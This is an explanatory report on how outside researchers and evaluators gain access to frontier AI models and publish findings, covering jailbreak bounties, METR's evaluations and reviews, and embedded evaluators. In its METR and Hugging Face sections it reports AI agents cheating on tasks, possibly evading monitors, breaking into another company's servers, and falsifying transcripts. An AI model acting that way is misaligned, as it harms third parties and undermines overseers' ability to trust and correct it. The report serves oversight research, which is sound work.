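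After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic started a bug bounty that pays people for reporting jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests. Cohere permitted deliberate stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer with comprehensive protections and argued that governments should require such protections if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

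In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published a safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them. Adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour covers only the adopter's own systems. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement does not name any frontier developer as an adopter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside security research, and that neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

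Developers have put more effort into bounties than into general protection. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that this bounty excludes jailbreaks, and that OpenAI handles some of them through private bounties on particular harms. Researchers must apply to join OpenAI's bounty for biological risks, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

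OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) examine the terms of these bounties in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Both work at organisations that support AI safety research, and both have reported jailbreaks to developers. Participants submit their findings to the company, which grades them against criteria that participants can't see. They may not discuss the findings elsewhere without the company's consent, and Anthropic applies this rule even to jailbreaks it has already fixed.

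Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects the public. There may be reason to keep the exact prompts confidential for longer, since a prompt that bypasses one company's safeguards may also bypass another's. That risk is also a reason to let the researcher warn the other company, which these agreements do not clearly allow. The agreements also make a bounty a poor basis for research, because participants can't freely publish how often the safeguards failed or how long the company took to repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix.

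Anthropic already runs a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though reporters are not paid. They can report the same flaw to other companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave interpret this openness as a response to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. The channel shows that a developer can accept such reports without permanently silencing the people who make them.

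Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, and exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let them explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

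### Reporting flaws that outsiders find

In 2025, many of the researchers behind the safe harbour proposal published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which considers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Outsiders, it observes, tend either to email the developer, who may never reply, or to post the flaw on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the paper's three recommendations. People reporting flaws would use a standard form and follow good-faith rules, companies would provide the two safe harbours, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass reports to every affected company and track the response. The centre matters because models built on similar data or designs often share flaws, and a report sent to one developer does not reach the others.

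In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre presented a working version of the form, an open-source tool called FLARE-AI, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They designed it after surveying 12 existing reporting systems, which required different information, classified harms in incompatible ways and had different disclosure rules. A user fills in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and the tool selects the developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive the report. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. FLARE-AI handles much of the reporter's paperwork, but it can't make a developer reply or protect her if the developer suspends her.

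### What the researcher programmes offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run programmes that subsidise outside research. The table lists their terms, with OpenAI's taken from its application page and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic's terms date from March 2026, Google's from June and OpenAI's from June and August.

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Google Gemini Academic Program |
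|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and non-profits doing research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Faculty, staff, PhD students and others at academic institutions or academic research organisations |
| What they get | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | API credits (no amount stated) and higher rate limits |
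| Models | Publicly available models | Standard public models | Models on the Gemini API |
| Who selects | OpenAI, every three months | Anthropic, monthly | Google, monthly |
| Conditions | Usage policies apply; suspended researchers can appeal | Usage policy applies; no reasons given for rejection | Google can remove credits and access at its discretion |

These programmes mostly make ordinary access cheaper. None of them offers weights, information about training, or unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic state that their usual rules still apply. A student who receives $1,000 to study jailbreaks can therefore lose her account for attempting them. Companies also choose which research to fund, which is itself a conflict of interest.

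Anthropic can exempt researchers from its usage policy only if they already work closely with one of its employees, and that employee must start the approval process. This fits the complaint Longpre and colleagues heard in 2024 that connections to a company improve a researcher's access. Anthropic has a practical reason for standardising the programme, though, since it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants.

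Fine-tuning is usually a separate product. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that OpenAI sold one form of fine-tuning through its public API. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API and refers researchers to a preview on Amazon's cloud service. Google's page for researchers listed fine-tuning and token probabilities in October 2025 but listed neither in June 2026. Google may still offer both, but researchers who rely on either would need to check.

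The same comparison found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, though Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published the weights of their frontier models. A researcher with enough computing power could fine-tune these models, keep fixed copies and test them without an account, which made the weights far more useful to her than $1,000 in credits.

Companies have been more generous to scientists who use AI than to those who study it. Anthropic's programme for scientific projects offered up to $20,000 in credits in 2025, according to UBC Advanced Research Computing's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). That maximum was 20 times the usual grant for safety research. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 researchers as part of a $250 million initiative. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT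 for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the first 10,000 places would go to users at a limited number of universities. Free ChatGPT access may help a chemist a great deal, but it is a poor substitute for API credits for researchers who need to run thousands of controlled tests.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026, some of the strongest systems became unavailable even to researchers who could pay for them. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

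Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview could not run even a black-box test on it. They could study much of Astra's behaviour, but they could learn little about what the unrestricted system can do from a refusal to help with a cyberattack. Credits did not solve these problems, because OpenAI's apply only to public models and Anthropic's programme excludes nonpublic ones. Anthropic reserves its nonpublic models for a very small number of partners that test models before release.

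The security case for these restrictions is strong. A public release relies on safeguards to stop misuse, and researchers keep finding ways around them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one recent jailbreak obtained cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, releasing it first only to people who defend that software gives them time to fix the flaws. Research accounts are also a risk. The key that thieves stole from METR gave access only to public models, but a key to a restricted model would have been much more valuable to them.

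Restricting access makes claims about the most capable systems the hardest to check. If a developer reports that its model can or can't carry out an attack, only the company and the people it selected can repeat the test. Outsiders can study older models instead, but those may lack the abilities that led to the restriction. By the time a wider release lets outsiders test the claim, governments may already have acted on it. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests how quickly a government can act on an alleged jailbreak. While access was suspended, outside researchers had little chance to test the allegation.

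*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety. A developer could follow that recommendation and still refuse most applicants. Security concerns are a reason to check researchers' identities, monitor their use and limit how many have access, but they don't require the developer to choose the researchers. The outside vetting that Longpre and colleagues proposed for public models could also work for restricted ones if the institutions doing it could protect the access keys.

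## Tests and report reviews agreed with developers

Developers give a few outside organisations access that no customer can buy. Under a contract, an evaluator might test a model before its release, read its raw reasoning, or see passages of a risk report that the public version leaves out. Some evaluators run their own experiments on a model, while others check a safety case that the developer has already written. Evaluators need such agreements only for closed models, not open-weight ones. METR's *Featured Research* lists most of its model evaluations since 2023 as partnerships, but lists its three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement.

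### From invitation to publication

A developer decides whom to invite and what kind of work to ask for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to judge what a model can do. Before GPT-5's release, for example, teams tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems.

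In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's experiments rather than running their own. OpenAI chose this approach for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It had fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated experiments on that scale. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. The third kind is expert probing, in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. One panel tried biological scenarios on a model that answers even harmful requests, then rated how much it would help an expert compared with a novice.

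The parties also have to agree on which version of the model the evaluator will test and for how long. A company may keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early may get an unfinished version, and one who waits for the final version has less time to test it. By default, OpenAI provides models that are public or ready for release. For some tests it also provides versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

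OpenAI may also give evaluators information to help them interpret their results, such as selected internal test scores. Some evaluators get the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal when the model is deliberately underperforming. When necessary, OpenAI agrees not to retain data from the tests.

Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt lets evaluators publish research based on their work if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and that version's outputs. Under another excerpt, research results from the publicly available version are not confidential. An evaluator may therefore be able to publish more after a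 release, but results from an early snapshot or a version without safeguards stay confidential if that version is never released to the public. Most confidentiality duties in this second excerpt end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. OpenAI also treats the contract terms as confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare different evaluators' agreements.

Before publication, OpenAI checks a manuscript for confidential information and factual accuracy. The accuracy check leaves more room for disagreement, because OpenAI and the evaluator may dispute whether a test shows that a model is dangerous. The results then appear in the evaluator's report, OpenAI's system card (the document describing a new model's tests and risks), or both.

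### Two tests, three years apart

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to OpenAI's technical report, the team had early versions of the model but not the final one, and could not fine-tune it. The team found these versions ineffective at copying themselves and surviving without human help. To judge the released model reliably, the team would have needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI did not report how many days the team had for testing.

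METR (2026) had much better access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model in Codex, its software for coding agents, and updated answers to key questions from a questionnaire about risks inside the company. METR used the models through an API and does not mention access to the weights or state how many days it had.

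METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
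|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion was less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

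METR also could not establish whether training was making OpenAI's models better behaved or just better at evading the company's monitoring. It explained that a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cases of cheating and concealment, since this suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasts this with a finding by Apollo Research, another group with early access. Remarks about being tested appeared far less often in GPT-5.6's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. The newer model may have noticed tests less often or noticed them without writing so, and counting the remarks can't distinguish the two.

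OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

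### Reviewing a developer's own case

An evaluator reviewing a risk report starts with the developer's case and looks for weak arguments and missing evidence, whereas in an independent assessment it chooses the questions, gathers evidence and builds its own case about how dangerous a model is. A reviewer can learn things about a company that no test of the model would reveal, but the company has already chosen which risks to discuss and which experiments to run.

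In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a full draft of a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange that followed. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This mattered because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

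METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the newer model. It agreed that the risk was low but had three significant and nine minor criticisms, down from six and 17 in an earlier version of the review.

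METR judges redactions by what kinds of information the company removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. In 2025 METR found the redactions justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data, and the public version showed where text was missing. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise one redacted argument, about differences in capability between models, because METR's own conclusions depended on it. Readers of the final version could see that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computation, but not the estimate itself.

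METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that contains five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the fifth. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

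These checks cover only text that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately. METR did not assess whether any of those answers belonged in the public report, but it marked where they had affected its opinion. The label "Issue resolved by private correspondence" means that METR dropped a criticism because of information it received privately that is not in the report.

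In other cases METR kept a criticism but made it less severe. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR initially had a significant criticism of the evidence about this. METR reduced the criticism to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared more about the results. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, which its staff had then checked in a basic way.

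Private answers could also count against Anthropic. One test measured whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR learned that the test had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers can see how such information changed METR's opinion but have to trust METR that the change was reasonable.

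Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous research abilities in Opus 4.6. The survey asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five employees at first answered that this was likely or already possible. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them, and it worried that they might have felt pressured.

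METR then reviewed a separate section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on AI systems automating research, and asked about the survey again. Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore called the claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold inaccurate. METR's own account in March had been too favourable for the same reason. The survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately, also offered "<50%" as the lowest probability, so the answers couldn't distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent from one who thought it was 49 per cent.

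METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports since release that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated research in any dangerous field. In March, it had also been more confident because the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents. Such evidence becomes available only after release, and the reviews themselves came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6, though they could correct the public record and improve Anthropic's next report.

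METR wrote two versions of the May review. The original assesses the report as Anthropic first shared it, and the updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends the original, which preserves the criticisms that prompted those corrections. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November, according to METR's list of updates.

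Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the March and May reviews, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto publication of either review, but it let METR disclose from the start that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

### The Frontier Risk Report

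METR got more editorial freedom for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Because the report covered companies rather than a new model, METR didn't have to fit the work around a release date.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI progress was changing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR also wrote a public report on all four companies, which is more than 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

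The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before planned publication and made minor edits in response, to improve accuracy or add information. A company could therefore keep a fact out of the report but could not demand a different conclusion about the risks.

The companies still had considerable influence. Each company could leave the project without METR announcing it, until the company approved the disclosure of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without notice in the text. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies,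 so the report is a poor guide to which of them manages the risks best.

The table compares the terms for publishing METR's work.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Reviews of Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company block publication? | Yes, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | Yes, under a general veto | No, but it could withdraw earlier without an announcement |
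| Could METR disclose redactions? | Not stated | Yes | Yes, but it did so only for highly relevant ones |
| What changed because of the company's review? | No conclusions, and nothing METR considered problematic | One minor criticism reworded in March, nothing in May | Some supporting details removed, minor edits to the draft |

OpenAI gave up its right of approval for METR's Frontier Risk Report, but it had that right again when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol about a month after publishing the report. METR tentatively plans to repeat the Frontier Risk Report process in late 2026.

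### Can evaluators keep a developer's secrets?

Developers have a serious security argument against giving evaluators deeper access. Every outside organisation with a key to an unreleased model, or with notes on how the company trained it, is another target for thieves. RUSI convened three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers, and published the resulting framework in May 2026 with financial support from Google. It identifies seven types of risk:

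- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists

RUSI rates how severe these risks are for six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. Deeper access improves an evaluation but also increases risk, so RUSI proposes measures that fit the risk, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it after a fixed time. It assigns some measures to developers, some to evaluators, and some to both.

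METR's own rules follow much the same principles. METR (2026) explained in August that it sorts data into four categories. The first and least sensitive is published material. The second covers unpublished work on public models and the keys to those models. The third covers private models, hidden reasoning and models without safeguards. The fourth covers a developer's most sensitive information, such as its training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR restricts the last two categories to approved staff and keeps them behind information barriers. Researchers can work more freely with the first two.

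Attackers tested this system twice in 2026. In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put an AI-written app on the server, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login protection. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange error messages. The developer's system also didn't allow a spending limit on that kind of key, so better controls on either side could have reduced the loss.

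The information barriers worked in this case, since the researcher's key gave access only to public models. They worked less well in May, when attackers were systematically probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through the website where it publishes transcripts. The database should have contained only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any non-public data.

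The May incident supports the developers' concern, because METR's rules depended on people putting data in the right place, and METR avoided a leak partly through luck. It does not support refusing all access, because the exposed material was model outputs, which a thief could not have used to run the model. Evaluators who held weights or training details would need much stronger protection than METR had that spring, and developers could provide some of it by letting evaluators work on the developers' own systems. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. A small non-profit may struggle to pay for all this, so strict security requirements could leave developers with even fewer evaluators to choose from.

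## Outside researchers working inside developers

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer for an agreed period, using its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026 and announced the first ones that autumn. Evaluators usually get much less access. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI in June, through an API.

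### What embedding adds

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run agents. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

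Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development, which is only partly right. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of the agents ran on an unreleased model, but others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose final version METR had already tested in June. However, the June test did not recreate the conditions inside OpenAI, where many thousands of agents ran at once on shared software. The incident therefore supports Apollo's point about company procedures better than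 its point about timing.

Training records could help show whether OpenAI's models were behaving better or just evading its monitors, a question METR left open in June. An evaluator with access to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, could run each one and read what it did. If the monitors raised fewer alarms at later checkpoints but the evaluator found as much cheating as before, the training had probably taught the model to hide the cheating.

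Logs record what agents did in ordinary use, and an evaluator who can read the monitoring code can look for behaviour that the monitor would miss. METR had done some work of this kind before either company made its pledge. It lists an exercise from March 2026 in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found by testing a public model.

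Talking with staff also helps, because an outsider may not know which records exist or which ones matter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying of employees, "They tell you what you're missing."

### The Hugging Face investigation

Before the companies made their pledges, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident at its offices for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first invited them for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together and to run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August, after telling the company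 in their second report that the data was incomplete.

The investigation covered seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, and why they joined the attack. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims. The investigation was also not designed to determine whether OpenAI had been careless or whether its remedies would work, which a regulator would probably want to know.

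The investigators' two main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. OpenAI provided the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. Until then, the investigators had thought that a term they kept seeing on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after their second visit, their report might have contained this mistake.

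Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The investigators describe these agents as often unreliable, and Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that their outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' automated classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that they combined the two categories. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, and OpenAI raised its usual limits so that they could process the data quickly. OpenAI therefore supplied the evidence for an investigation of itself and apparently much of the computing used to analyse it.

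OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Almost everything in an inquiry into an internal incident is non-public, so OpenAI had great power over what evidence readers would see. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, although a private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of how long the transcripts were. METR reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

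The investigators also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They worried that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers have good reason to trust the main facts, but less reason to trust the report's presentation of how serious they are.

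The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Because they could read the agents' reasoning, they could also conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the test answers. By comparing that reasoning with information about the actual test, they found that the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. Hugging Face's server records would show the break-in but could not have revealed this.

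Other findings are less certain. The investigators could not explain why so many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they knew their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The falsifications they saw were minor, but even complete logs may be unreliable if agents can alter them. Readers can't repeat the work because OpenAI has not published the full transcripts and one of the models was internal-only.

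### The September pledges and the October talks

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that day. A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

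Neither pledge settled who would decide which information was too sensitive to publish. Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who were cited in an October Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that a report might reveal trade secrets or that an evaluator might take them to a rival. One person said two measures to prevent this were under discussion. Company employees might watch the embedded teams at work, and evaluators might have to stay away from a company's competitors while embedded there.

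Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. But with new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

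The companies' replies are compatible with much of what the anonymous sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied only seeking approval of the full text, and a company that can remove any confidential passage may not need to approve the rest. Reuters had also seen a contract of the kind already in use, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. One source indicated that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, at least towards some evaluators.

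METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on their access. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter from evaluators setting out minimum conditions for their work.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and CNA carried Reuters' account of them. The company is developing three tiers:

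- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. They can challenge the redactions publicly.
- Those in the third have access similar to an employee's and roughly the same publication rights as the second tier.

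METR is in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

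SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

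Anthropic's tiers for outside evaluators address a real problem, because a company has little reason to show its most sensitive systems to people it has never worked with. But they also let Anthropic grant evaluators their independence over time. A new evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish its first findings, and Anthropic then decides whether the evaluator may move up a tier. This gives an evaluator that wants to move up a reason to avoid early disputes. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for moving up, or by giving first-tier evaluators the right to disclose that it had blocked a report.

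### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it presented as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations that study the behaviour and internal workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors might receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible, depending on their task. Each agreement covers a narrower selection, and AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

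METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample from checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts, along with the alarms OpenAI's monitors raised. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October. A second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

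Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest, and each will list questions that it could not assess.

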